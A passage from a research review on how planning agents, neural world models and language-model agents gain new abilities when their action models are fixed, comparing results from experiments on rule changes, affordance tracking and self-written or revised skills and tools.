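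The new operator would also stop working if the door moved by even one square, because the learner had practised only with the door in its old place. In a longer run of 50,000 attempts at the second puzzle, one learner produced 9,049 versions of the operator with different preconditions, the last at attempt 29,500. Later versions mostly required fewer conditions and replaced the earlier ones, so an agent that froze its model right after its first success would have kept an operator that applied in far fewer situations.

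### Changing the routine behind an operator

An agent can also regain a lost ability without any change to its operators. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) used a crafting task modelled on Minecraft. On a 12-by-12 grid, the agent breaks trees for logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, builds a tap to draw rubber from a tree, and combines the materials into a pogo stick. Its planner can do all this from the start. The experimenters then changed the rules without telling the agent how the new ones worked.

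In the hardest of these changes, rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, and the agent has to stand one square away and place the tap in front of it. The existing operator for extracting rubber fails, and the planner can't represent the arrangement that would work because it has no fluent for standing one square away from a tree.

When an operator's predicted effects don't appear, RAPid-Learn starts a reinforcement learner at that point in the plan. The learner receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching any state from which the planner can complete the task. It loses 350 for an irreversible mistake that makes the goal unreachable, and 1 for every other step. Two of RAPid-Learn's three versions also steer the learner toward new actions and objects, on the assumption that whatever is new probably caused the failure. The agent stores the learned routine under the operator that failed and runs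 it whenever that operator fails again.

With the new rubber tree, the best version of RAPid-Learn needed about 28,500 steps to adapt and then succeeded in 95 percent of attempts. Two comparison agents, which carried over what they had learned under the old rules and kept training, never found a reliable solution. When trees could be broken only with an axe, the same version of RAPid-Learn adapted in 2,350 steps and reached 95 percent. The comparison agents took 98,000 and 557,000 steps and reached 90 and 92 percent. When the agent had to scrape planks directly from trees, one version of RAPid-Learn succeeded 96 percent of the time, but the other two ended at 86 and 87 percent, below both comparison agents.

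Goel and Shukla's team left turning a learned routine into a proper operator for future work. The planner's description of rubber extraction therefore stays the same, and it becomes true again because the agent now does something different when it carries out the operator. Nilsson and Fikes's distinction between an operator and the routine it stands for matters here because a freeze that covered only the operators would leave this method running, and the agent would keep gaining abilities.

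One of the agent's repairs also created a new problem. After it learned to draw rubber in the new way, the next step of its old plan was to break the tree, but this kind of tree doesn't break. The plan stalled again, and the agent had to learn another routine before it could finish.

### Harmful changes and a helpful one

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of its competence an agent keeps after a rule change, before it adapts. It tested five changes to a 13-step version of the pogo-stick task. Some agents combined a planner with a learner, as in RAPid-Learn, while others relied on learning alone. All of them succeeded every time under the original rules, though the agents without a planner needed four million training steps to do so. The table gives the average results over ten runs for the basic version of each type of agent on the four harmful changes.

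| Rule change | Agent | Success right after the change | Success after adapting | Steps to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe | Planner and learner | 31% | 100% | 68,160 |
| | Learner alone | 0% | 97% | 114,240 |
| Agent must stand one square from the trader | Planner and learner | 50% | 96% | 96,480 |
| | Learner alone | 6% | 96% | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the oak logs | Planner and learner | 59% | 95% | 66,400 |
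| | Learner alone | 0% | 92% | 701,760 |
| Crafting table is on fire | Planner and learner | 0% | 95% | 252,000 |
| | Learner alone | 0% | 96% | 127,200 |

The column for success right after the change comes closest in these studies to measuring a frozen agent. It may somewhat overstate the planner's success, because the untrained learner takes over when a plan stalls and could occasionally find a solution by chance. The planner adapted faster in three cases, but the pure learner mastered the fire in about half as many steps, contrary to the paper's statement that the combined agents were faster on every change. A simulation can easily run tens of thousands of steps, but Goel and Wei's team point out that a real robot would rarely get to take so many.

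The fifth change was helpful. The experimenters added a chest to the world, along with an action for approaching it. An agent that collected the chest's contents received all the ingredients for the pogo stick at once. The agents with planners ignored the chest because they explore only when an operator fails, and their old plan still worked.

The pure learners continued to explore, kept success rates of 98 to 100 percent, and finished about three steps sooner on average. (The paper's formula for this measure has the opposite sign from its table, but its discussion describes the result as an improvement.) In one of the two versions, the gain was about as large as its variation between runs, so the evidence that learners exploit helpful changes is weak. Why the planners missed the chest is much more certain, because it follows from their design.

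A planner that learns only from failure therefore overlooks plans that it underrates, just as the frozen robot does. The agents that ignored the chest succeeded as often as before, so only a comparison with a faster agent would have shown that they were missing a faster plan.

### Repairing the model itself

HYDRA instead edits the planner's description of the world. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes versions built for a pole-balancing task, a clone of the game Angry Birds, and the pogo-stick task. HYDRA's models are written in a planning language that, unlike the situation calculus discussed earlier, can represent events and processes outside the agent's control, such as the flight of a bird after it leaves the slingshot.

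After each plan, HYDRA simulates what should have happened according to its model and compares the result with what it saw. Its basic measure of inconsistency is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖

where n is the length of the record, sᵢ is the observed state at step i, ŝᵢ is the predicted one, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The factor γ is between 0 and 1, so early differences count for more than later ones, which may just be small measurement errors that have built up. If the score exceeds a threshold, HYDRA concludes that the world no longer fits its model and searches for a change to the model that would bring the two back into line.

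The designers set the threshold by hand to match the quality of each model. The threshold is 0.009 for pole balancing, where the model is nearly exact. The Angry Birds model is much rougher, so its score is based only on how high each bird flies and which pigs survive, and the threshold is 10. One pig that unexpectedly lives or dies adds 50 to the score, enough to trigger a repair.

HYDRA also replans, which is different from this kind of repair. In the pogo-stick task, breaking a tree yields a random number of logs, but the model always predicts the maximum. If the agent gets too few, it updates its count and plans to break another tree. A robot with a frozen model could do the same, because only the fluents change. Mohan and colleagues note that replanning assumes the model is right and the information about the current state was wrong. Replanning therefore doesn't help when the model itself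 has become wrong.

Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapts to some types of change after only a few interactions, and that people can understand the repairs because each one changes a meaningful part of the model. For example, if gravity in the Angry Birds game became weaker, a repair could lower the model's value for gravity, and the planner would then aim correctly at every target. This works because the model already includes gravity as an adjustable quantity. They recommend that designers represent as many relevant aspects of the world as is practical, since a richer model makes more repairs possible. *Coltrane*, a more recent system by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), also aims to recognise an important change at once and characterise it from a limited number of observations.

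HYDRA could respond if an accidental push on a wedged bar opened a drawer, because its model would have predicted that the drawer would be shut. It also checks for unfamiliar types of object, so it could notice a strange chest before anything had failed. In the pogo-stick task, however, the agent opens chests and tries to mine unfamiliar objects only if its main plan and its dealings with traders haven't produced a pogo stick. An ordinary steel bar wouldn't trigger the check for unfamiliar objects, because only its use as a lever would be new.

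The planner experiments in *SPOTTER*, *RAPid-Learn* and *NovelGym* aren't independent confirmation of one another, because the papers share several authors and use similar grid worlds. In each case, the experimenters wrote the gap into the agent's model or changed the rules from outside. The results therefore show how much a gap harms performance, but not how often an agent would create one by building things itself.

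### Early tests of neural world models

Neural networks have no list of operators to leave incomplete, so researchers test them by changing something in the world and checking whether the networks adapt their behaviour. One such test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), dates from 2020 and was inspired by experiments on rodents and people.

Suppose a world has two exits, the first with a reward of 4 and the second with a reward of 2, so the agent learns to head for the first exit from almost everywhere. The first exit's reward then drops to 1, and from then on the agent sees only the area around that exit. An agent that uses its model well should then head for the second exit, even from places it hasn't revisited since the change. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) used a simplified version of this test and found that two well-known learned world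 models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly.

Such networks struggle partly because they keep training on old experience. Records from before the change contradict the new ones, but if the agent deletes all the old records, the network forgets the rest of the world. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposed deleting only the old records close to new ones. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) then made the test harder by adding random rewards and, in one version, transition probabilities that change over time.

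LoCA is only indirect evidence about frozen action models. In the original test, rewards change but the effects of actions don't, so an accurate action model stays accurate. A poor score means that the agent didn't apply a new fact about one place to its decisions elsewhere, which can also happen when the agent isn't frozen. The 2024 version, in which transition probabilities change, is closer to the present question, but it still doesn't make any new actions possible.

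### A model that tracks which actions are possible

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGWM*, tested world models in games where the agent's own actions open up new ones. They define an action as structure-changing if it alters the set of actions whose preconditions hold. If F(s) is that set in state s, and action a leads from s to s′, then

SC(s, a) = 1 if F(s′) ≠ F(s), and 0 otherwise.

In the survival game Craftax, crafting a wooden pickaxe is structure-changing because it lets the agent mine stone, whereas taking a step normally isn't. Structure-changing events typically make up 5 to 15 percent of all steps. The game's rules never change, so these events unlock affordances for the agent.

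Zhang and colleagues argue that an ordinary world model learns what tends to follow an action but not when the action is possible. If stone usually appears after mining in the training data, the model may predict stone even for an agent with no pickaxe. The model then bases its next prediction on stone that doesn't exist, and the errors build up.

Their remedy, AGWM, adds a checklist of affordances to a standard recurrent network. In KeyDungeon, a small game they made for the purpose, the checklist has five entries: find the key, pick it up, reach the door, unlock it, and reach the goal. Each entry has one number for whether the agent has achieved it and another for whether its prerequisites are in place. Four more numbers track the links between entries, for a total of 14. One small network predicts whether an action will change the checklist, and another predicts the new checklist. A fixed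 rule prevents any entry from switching on before its prerequisites have been met.

Zhang and colleagues compared AGWM with the same network without a checklist. They gave each model ten real steps of a game and had it predict the next eight without seeing them. In the MiniHack task, where the agent has to drink a levitation potion before it can cross a stretch of lava, AGWM's error on the first predicted step was higher than the plain model's, at 388 against 238. By the eighth step, AGWM's error had grown 5.5-fold to 2,148, while the plain model's had grown 73.7-fold to 17,565.

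The plain model's error figures are inconsistent, however. Its reported average error over the eight steps is 1,496, but the error at the eighth step alone would make the average at least 2,195. Either one of these numbers is wrong or they were calculated differently, so the 73.7-fold growth needs checking.

Results in the other games depended on how visible the events were. In two games designed so that every structure-changing event recoloured two squares, AGWM's error was lower than the plain model's by factors of about 102 and 12. In Crafter, another survival game, its error was slightly higher (5.56 against 5.07). In Craftax it was about 22 times higher, though both errors were tiny. Zhang and colleagues explain that a new tool in Crafter changes only a small icon on the screen, so information about the tool barely helps to predict the picture. A model can therefore be wrong about whether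 the agent can mine stone and still predict almost every pixel correctly. This makes prediction error a poor measure of whether a model reflects the agent's current abilities.

A more direct test measures whether the model detects that an action is structure-changing. On Craftax, AGWM detected 98.6 percent of these actions and the plain model detected 2.5 percent, which is below the 5.9 percent expected from guessing. On Crafter, both scored zero.

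The Craftax comparison is uneven, though, because AGWM has a component trained to detect these events using the game's true list of available actions, while the plain model received no such training. The researchers instead tested whether a simple linear formula fitted to the plain model's internal state could recover the answer. A low score could mean that the network lacks the information or stores it in a form that a linear formula can't recover. The gap was much smaller on a different Craftax measure, which covers the status of every affordance at the next step. The plain model scored 90.8 percent and AGWM scored 99.6 percent.

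### What a frozen checklist shows

Zhang and colleagues also ran AGWM on KeyDungeon with its checklist frozen at the start of the game. The average error was 5.76, compared with 5.23 when the model updated the checklist itself and 4.95 when the researchers supplied the correct one. The plain model's error was 9.19. Updating the checklist reduced the error by about as much as results varied between training runs, so having a checklist mattered far more than keeping it current. A checklist of zeros did worst, with an error of 19.54, because the network had not been trained on one.

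On versions of KeyDungeon with unfamiliar rules, an outdated checklist even did slightly better than one the model updated. Over eight steps, the error grew 1.17-fold with the outdated checklist and 1.34-fold with the updated one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the outdated checklist, though wrong about the new rules, at least resembled the training inputs. In another KeyDungeon test that varied the amount of training data, the checklist helped when data was scarce but made no difference with the full set of 112 sequences.

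These results don't show that a frozen action model does little harm, because the part of AGWM that corresponds to the action model is fixed in every version. That part is the set of prerequisites connecting the checklist's entries, which the researchers wrote by hand for each game, along with the list of possible affordances. The checklist itself corresponds to the fluents, since it records which affordances the agent has at the moment. An agent with a frozen checklist is therefore more like one that doesn't notice the drawer is open than one that doesn't know about levers.

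AGWM's successes are evidence that a fixed set of prerequisites is enough to track unlocked affordances. In one test, the researchers trained it on the two lower levels of Craftax's tools and tested it on the two higher ones, where it still detected 87.9 percent of structure-changing events. The network hadn't trained on the higher tools, but they were already on its checklist of prerequisites. If a player found a use for an object that the researchers hadn't listed, the checklist would have no entry for it.

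Lost affordances are also a problem. The definition of a structure-changing event includes actions that remove options, but AGWM's update rule only lets entries switch on. An agent that glued a drawer shut would need a checklist whose entries can also switch off. The method depends on the update rule, though, since errors on Craftax grew about 137-fold over eight steps without it, compared with 1.1-fold with it.

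All these measurements are of predictions, not of how often an agent reaches its goals. Whether better predictions improve the agent's choices depends on how it uses them.

### When the list of available actions is wrong

In 2026, Khetarpal and colleagues directly tested the choice of moves with a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. In the test mentioned earlier, wrong information about which moves would work ruined the search even though the simulator was perfect. A simulator can evaluate only the moves that the search gives it, and a list full of impossible moves uses up the search's few tries.

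They then replaced the simulator with a language model that predicted the result of each move from a written description of the table. The task was to move three blocks close to one another, and the search could run four simulations of up to ten moves each. When the search considered every move, it found no reward in any of the four simulations, and the robot never finished within ten steps. When the language model first listed the moves it predicted were possible and the search considered only those, the search found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. With a correct list from a conventional program, the search needed 2.5 simulations, and the robot finished in two steps.

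The advantage persisted with more blocks, though the scores were low. With five blocks, the robot's average reward was 1.56 with the language model's list and 0.79 without it. With seven, it was 0.21 with the list and −0.84 without. Each average comes from only four runs, and with seven blocks the spread between runs (0.62) was larger than the average reward.

The language model built its lists from a few general rules in its instructions, for example that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. That rule stays correct however the robot rearranges the blocks. When the robot lifts a red block off a blue one, the rule adds the blue block to the list. If the robot had kept its first list, the blue block would be missing. Freezing a rule about availability is therefore much less damaging than freezing the list it produces.

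### When an agent makes its own novelty

In all of these experiments, someone other than the agent decided in advance what new possibilities there would be. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) constructed a task in which the novelty comes instead from the agent's own changing behaviour. The agent tries to act in ways that it can learn to predict but would predict badly if it stopped learning. Its score is how much continued learning reduces its prediction error.

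An agent that stops learning can't do well on this score because it produces no reduction to measure. The result shows that in some tasks every frozen agent falls short, whatever its size. But the score rewards learning by definition, so the result isn't evidence that a workshop robot or a software agent faces such a task.

In the experiments with actual networks, standard deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep their scores up as the task went on, whereas simpler linear networks did better and improved as they grew larger. An agent that can keep learning may therefore still fail to keep up with the changes it causes. If it learns badly, its results may be similar to those of an agent with a frozen model.

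### Sorting the results by kind of affordance

Fixed operators handled unlocked affordances, meaning known actions that become possible only after earlier ones, without difficulty. Under the original rules, the planners in *NovelGym* made the pogo stick every time, although most of its 13 steps have to be unlocked. For instance, the agent can trade platinum for titanium only once it has mined some platinum. The first puzzle in *SPOTTER* is similar, since the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Neural world models are less dependable here because their record of what the agent can currently do may be wrong, as AGWM's failure to detect any unlocking events on Crafter suggests. New preconditions or effects wouldn't fix this, because the failure is in tracking the state.

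The third puzzle in *SPOTTER* is the clearest example of composed affordances. Once the agent had an operator for moving the ball, it could reach a goal it had never pursued by planning alone. This supports the logical argument that new combinations of correct operators need no new knowledge. However, the agents in these experiments have little to combine. They have a few dozen actions at most, and none of them builds a tool whose uses go much beyond what the designers had in mind.

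Agents needed to learn when their models lacked the new affordances. The planner in *SPOTTER* had no way to clear the door. In *NovelGym*, the success rates of the agents in the table ranged from zero to 59 percent right after a harmful change, and learning raised them to between 92 and 100 percent. The planners started learning only after a change had made a plan fail, and they did not learn in response to the chest, which would have saved them work.

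The boundary between composed and unmodelled affordances again depends on the level of description. Moving the ball was beyond the planner's operators, but the agent did it with low-level movements available from the start. Part of the routine for the new rubber tree, walking to the right square, also required only familiar steps. In both cases, a learner found the solution at a lower level than the one at which the planner works. The *RAPid-Learn* agent's operators were unchanged even after it learned to draw rubber from a tree it had previously been unable to tap.

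## Experiments with language models that write their own tools and procedures

The planners in the previous section needed thousands of practice steps to learn one new routine. A language model can write a routine in minutes, as instructions or as a program, and read it again later, all without changing its weights. Researchers have built many such agents since 2023. Some solve far more tasks with the procedures they have written, but others do worse than if they had written nothing.

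### Skills as stored procedures

Most of the recent experiments store procedures as skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and often scripts and reference documents. At the start of a task, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the full instructions if the skill looks useful.

In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a skill four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for stopping, and an interface with its name, inputs and outputs. They compare the conditions for starting and stopping to the preconditions and effects of a STRIPS operator. The comparison is loose for effects, because a STRIPS operator lists everything the action changes, whereas a stopping condition only marks when the job is done. An agent using a skill for stuck drawers might wedge a bar into the handle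 and push until the drawer opens. The stopping condition covers the drawer opening, but the agent has to rely on its weights to predict what a hard push does to the handle.

The best-known early example is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Voyager set itself increasingly difficult tasks, wrote a program for each one, and stored the programs that worked. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. When the researchers removed the step in which GPT-4 checked whether a program had achieved its task, Voyager collected 73 percent fewer different items.

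### One loop, step by step

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, describe a more general version of this loop. It starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web, and handles each question as follows:

1. A router searches the library for a suitable skill. If it finds none, the system can write a new one.
2. The language model follows the skill and gives an answer.
3. A judge compares this answer with the correct one.
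4. If the answer is wrong, the language model reads the record of the attempt, decides which skill was most to blame, and rewrites its instructions or code. If that skill has failed too often, the model designs a new one instead.
5. The system makes up a test for the changed skill and restores the old version if the test fails. Then it tries the question again.

Zhou and colleagues write the agent's behaviour as

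π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where M is the library and the sum runs over every skill c in it. The router picks skill c with probability μ, and the language model, having read c, takes action a in situation s with probability p. Only p depends on the language model's weights, so p never changes. Suppose the one skill for stuck drawers recommends pulling harder, and after reading it the model pushes a wedged bar with probability 0.01. If someone rewrites the skill to recommend the bar, the probability might rise to 0.9. The model would have behaved that way from the start if it had read the same text.

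This system's action model is split between the weights, which hold general knowledge of what actions do, and the library, which holds conditions and effects that the agent has written down. Only the weights are frozen, so the system as a whole, like the workshop robot that kept a file of notes, doesn't have a frozen action model.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting skills by comparing the full system with a version that used the same language model, retrieved skills and received feedback, but couldn't revise its skills. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that require web searches and other tools, the full system learned from 100 questions and then answered 66.0 percent of 65 new ones correctly, compared with 52.3 percent for the restricted version. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the full system learned from 788 questions and then answered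 38.7 percent of 342 new ones correctly, compared with 17.9 percent for the restricted version.

The GAIA result is hard to interpret because the agent never used most of its revised skills during the test. The gain of about nine questions must have come from a few skills or from something else, and chance could account for part of it. A stored procedure helps only if similar problems come up again, and the GAIA questions were too varied for a skill from one to suit another. But on the academic exam, the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on others.

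### Skills written without trying the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task comes with human-curated skills and a program that checks the result. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. On one task, detecting intruders in a network, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5 percent. The gains averaged 28.8 percentage points in natural science and 9.7 in mathematics. Li, Liu and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in a model's training data.

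In three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills. In the first session, an agent read the task, looked through the task's files and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. In the second session, an agent with no memory of the first session tried to solve the task using only those skills. The table gives the success rates.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
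|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents therefore scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written skills than with none, while curated skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. To find out why, Li and colleagues read the records of a few runs, most of which they chose because the conditions differed sharply.

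In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the skills. With Claude Code, the work of writing skills sometimes used up the effort meant for the task. In one run, the writing agent exported a 3D model correctly but left the file in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended before the solving agent produced anything.

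When agents did use the skills, they could repeat mistakes in them. One skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object included the claim that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres. Two solving agents ran its script without question, and their answers were off by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task contained a warning against this assumption. However, ten days after the runs, the checker was changed to accept the millimetre reading too. The example is therefore stronger evidence that agents trust what they find in a skill than evidence that this skill was wrong.

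The clearest success for self-written skills resulted from a leak. The agent that wrote the skill had worked in the same sandbox that the checker would later inspect, and the skill listed the exact items to be checked, so the solving agent in effect received the answers.

The agents' failure to use their skills can't by itself explain the drop, because an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as an agent that has none. Missing runs can explain only a little of it. Li and colleagues had results for 258 of 261 planned runs with Codex and 253 of 261 with Gemini CLI. If the missing runs were scored as failures but would have succeeded as often as the rest, they would lower each score by less than 1 point. Most of the drop on these two harnesses remains unexplained.

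The skills' failure to help is less surprising, because the writing agent could inspect the files but couldn't see a skill succeed or fail. It could therefore add little to what the next agent would have known or found anyway. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* argued that simulated runs and longer reasoning don't add evidence because they only process the same information again, and the same applies to writing these skills.

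In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) found that writing their own skills did not lower agents' scores in investment management, but barely raised them. They gave agents 12 kinds of task, such as building a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Excluding one model that failed every task, the average score was 0.366 with no skill, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones. The agents had 12 turns to write skills, reload them and solve the task, and the median amount of text they used doubled.

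Agents in the curated condition of this study also received tested programs that the other agents lacked, so the gain of 0.162 reflects tools as well as instructions. The gain was largest on tasks that relied most on calculation. Scores on one kind of portfolio problem rose from 0.247 to 0.719, while scores on extracting figures from company filings stayed at about 0.68. The portfolio problems depend on a table of 900 numbers. A language model that retypes such a table introduces small errors that change the answer, and the curated scripts avoided this by passing the numbers along directly. An agent can know exactly what an optimisation program does and still be unable to run it properly, so this part of the gain provides little evidence about action models.

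Bek and colleagues add that self-written skills might still help if agents could keep, test and correct them over many tasks, but their experiments didn't include this.

### Skills revised after trials

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let agents test their skills before the final evaluation. Agents attempted a separate training version of each SkillsBench task four times, using deliberately different strategies. Another agent compared the successes with the failures and wrote a skill. Fresh agents then used the skill, and the writing agent revised it after seeing where they went wrong. An independent auditor checked for answers copied from the training version and for signs that agents would overlook the skill. On 83 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 56.8 percent of the time with these skills, 43.6 percent with curated skills and 29.9 percent with no skills.

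*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same training and test tasks but also let the agent improve its method of revising skills. The agent follows a "meta-skill", a file of instructions for improving other skills. It runs the current skill on the training task, works out from the record why the attempt failed, writes one or two new versions, has them scored and reviewed, and chooses which to keep. It can write up to four versions for each task. Before revising the task skills, the agent applied the same procedure to the meta-skill itself, judging each change by how much the resulting skills improved on a set of practice problems.

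GPT-6 Luna did all of this work and was also the model tested, so it had no help from a stronger model. The table gives its success rates on the 83 test tasks.

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without trials | 42.9% |
| Written by SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Written by Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Written by Skill∞ with its improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

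One task is to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. The starting skill, which contained only generic advice, failed every test trial. On the training version, all 60 individual parts passed the check but a combined file failed. The agent traced this to parts that were in the wrong group or had the wrong coordinates. It wrote a script that handled both correctly, and the revised skill passed all five test trials.

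The improved meta-skill mainly required stronger evidence for accepting a new version. The original rule was to accept a version that scored no better than the old one if the change addressed a known failure. During practice, the agent noticed that it had accepted two versions in a row while the failure persisted, so it rewrote the rule to require signs of progress on that failure. With the new rule, it accepted 54 percent of tied versions, down from 83 percent.

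The 4.3-point lead over human-curated skills comes mostly from five mathematics tasks. With five trials per task, the lead is 18 of 415 trials, and the mathematics tasks account for 13 of those. Without them, it would be 5 trials in 390. The improvement over having no skill is much larger, at 63 trials.

That comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much performance an agent loses when its skill library is frozen along with its action model. An agent that could never add to its library would have stayed at 45.5 percent. But the agents in the final test couldn't change their skills either, because revision had already ended. Freezing the library after the agent has learned from earlier tasks therefore keeps most of the benefit, as long as the later tasks are similar.

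### How much of the difference comes from feedback

The SkillsBench and Skill∞ results are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models. The table from Tao and colleagues allows a fairer comparison on one model. Skills written without trials scored 42.9 percent, and skills written with trials and the original meta-skill scored 55.9 percent, 13 points higher. Improving the meta-skill, which also relied on observing the results of earlier revisions, added another 4.8 points.

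However, the 13 points are not due to feedback from trials alone. The revising agent could also read the training task's tests and reference solution. In the 3D example, the failed check showed that something was wrong with the combined file, but the rule for grouping the parts was in the reference solution. The agent could write several versions and keep the best, and it processed an average of 8.7 million tokens (word fragments) of input per skill. An agent that was told only whether each trial had passed would probably have gained less.

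Repeated revision seemed to matter. On a subset of tasks that researchers chose because revision had already helped, agents succeeded 12.5 percent of the time with no skill, 47.5 percent when the revising agent could write one version of the skill, and 82.5 percent when it could write eight. Because of that selection, these figures overstate the benefit for tasks in general.

*FreeEvolve* (2026) isolates the effect of feedback better by comparing two rewrites of a skill for improving other skills. A language model wrote one without seeing any results, while the other drew on the results of earlier attempts. The rewrite based on results did better in every environment and beat the original skill by 6.9 points on average.

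Feedback can help even when nobody supplies the right answers. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program whenever it lacks a tool for a question. The agent also writes a test for the program, runs both in a sandbox, and revises the program until it passes the test and a second model approves it. A separate process later merges similar tools and discards those that often fail. On 959 questions, many of them in mathematics and science, accuracy rose from 60.2 percent without tools to 83.2 percent with the full system.

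Shen and colleagues report intermediate scores of 69.1 percent without the second model's criticism and 77.3 percent with it. The 69.1 percent score may not be a separate measurement, because the mathematics, science and overall scores for that version are identical to those they report for a rival method, CRAFT. The final step, merging and discarding tools, raised the score from 77.3 to 83.2 percent.

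Running a program provides evidence that rereading it doesn't, because an error message depends on what the code did. But an agent that misunderstands a question will probably build the same misunderstanding into its test.

### Agents that change their own harness

An agent can also rewrite the software that controls how it uses its language model. *PACE* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small frozen models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The system first revises the model's prompts. When that stops helping, it proposes changes to the code for getting answers from the model, checking them and retrying after errors. It adopts a change only if the success rate on a separate set of questions rises by more than 2 points.

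The method outperformed the alternatives on all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, though the gains varied widely. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 81.8 to 88.9 percent on a general knowledge test and from 69.7 to 76.1 percent on a test of following precise instructions. On questions that combine several facts, the largest model improved from 59.6 to 77.4 percent, while the smallest improved only from 77.5 to 77.6 percent.

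Requiring evidence that a change helps before adopting it made a clear difference on one of the two benchmarks where Ling and colleagues tested this rule. When the system adopted every proposal instead, its score on following instructions fell from 76.1 to 72.3 percent, but its score on general knowledge fell only from 88.9 to 88.3 percent. In runs with the two smaller models, 80 of the 271 proposed changes that produced working code either didn't improve performance or made it worse. The models couldn't reliably predict which changes would help.

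Results were more mixed on simulated customer service, where the agent talks with a user over several turns. Ling and colleagues say that their method gave the best results in every configuration, but by their own figures it did worse with the smallest model on airline tasks. There, the unmodified agent solved 12 percent of the problems in all four attempts, and the modified agent solved 6 percent.

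The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding agent's whole program. The agent, which runs on a frozen language model, edits its own code. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions that later ones can build on. The agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better tools for editing files and a way of reviewing several possible solutions.

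A new editing tool of this kind is a composed affordance. It combines file operations that the language model already understood, so the agent can predict what the tool does by reading its code. The changes in PACE added even less knowledge. For instance, a program that asks the model the same question several times and takes a vote uses the same weights each time. It gets more out of what the weights contain, but the revised program for general-knowledge questions used about 3.6 times as many tokens per question as the original.

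### Choosing from a growing library

An agent that keeps writing tools has more to choose from. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, increased the number of tools available to a 9-billion-parameter model from 30 to 240. When the model saw descriptions of all 240, its accuracy fell to 34.5 percent. Accuracy stayed at 53.8 percent or above when the model saw only a short list of tools for each type of task.

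Their method makes these lists from earlier runs. It removes a tool's output from the record of a run and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. A tool whose output makes no difference can come off the list. The scoring doesn't depend on whether the answer was right, but the experimenters used correct answers to decide how long each list should be.

Curated skills also become less useful when there are too many. In SkillsBench, skills raised scores by an average of 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but by only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Khetarpal and colleagues saw a related effect in their block-stacking trials, where the search had few tries and a long list of moves used them up. An agent can therefore become less competent as it accumulates descriptions of what it has built, even if every description is correct. Removing some of them helps, even though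 the preconditions and effects in the rest stay the same.

### Checkers and knowledge already in the weights

In nearly all of these experiments, a program or an answer key determines whether an attempt succeeded. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only fields where such automatic scoring is reliable. In the case of the stuck drawer, a camera can confirm that the drawer is open but may not show that the push has cracked the handle. A robot that revised its skills using this check would learn to push harder without ever counting the damage against the skill.

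A second limit is that the agents may have learned few new facts about what actions do. If the weights already held every fact that a new skill relies on, the skill is a composed affordance, and even an agent with a frozen action model could in principle have worked it out. This may be largely true of Voyager, because players have written a great deal online about Minecraft's rules. Mathematics is another likely case. Skill∞ raised the success rate on the five mathematics tasks from 36 to 92 percent, but solving them probably required better procedures more than new facts about what any action does.

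Success on tasks an agent always failed before doesn't show that it learned something its weights lacked. In tests by Tao and colleagues, the agent never solved 19 of the tasks on its own or with human-curated skills, and it succeeded in 30.5 percent of trials on them with skills from Skill∞. But an agent can fail a task five times even if it knows every relevant fact, just as a planner with correct operators can fail to find a long plan.

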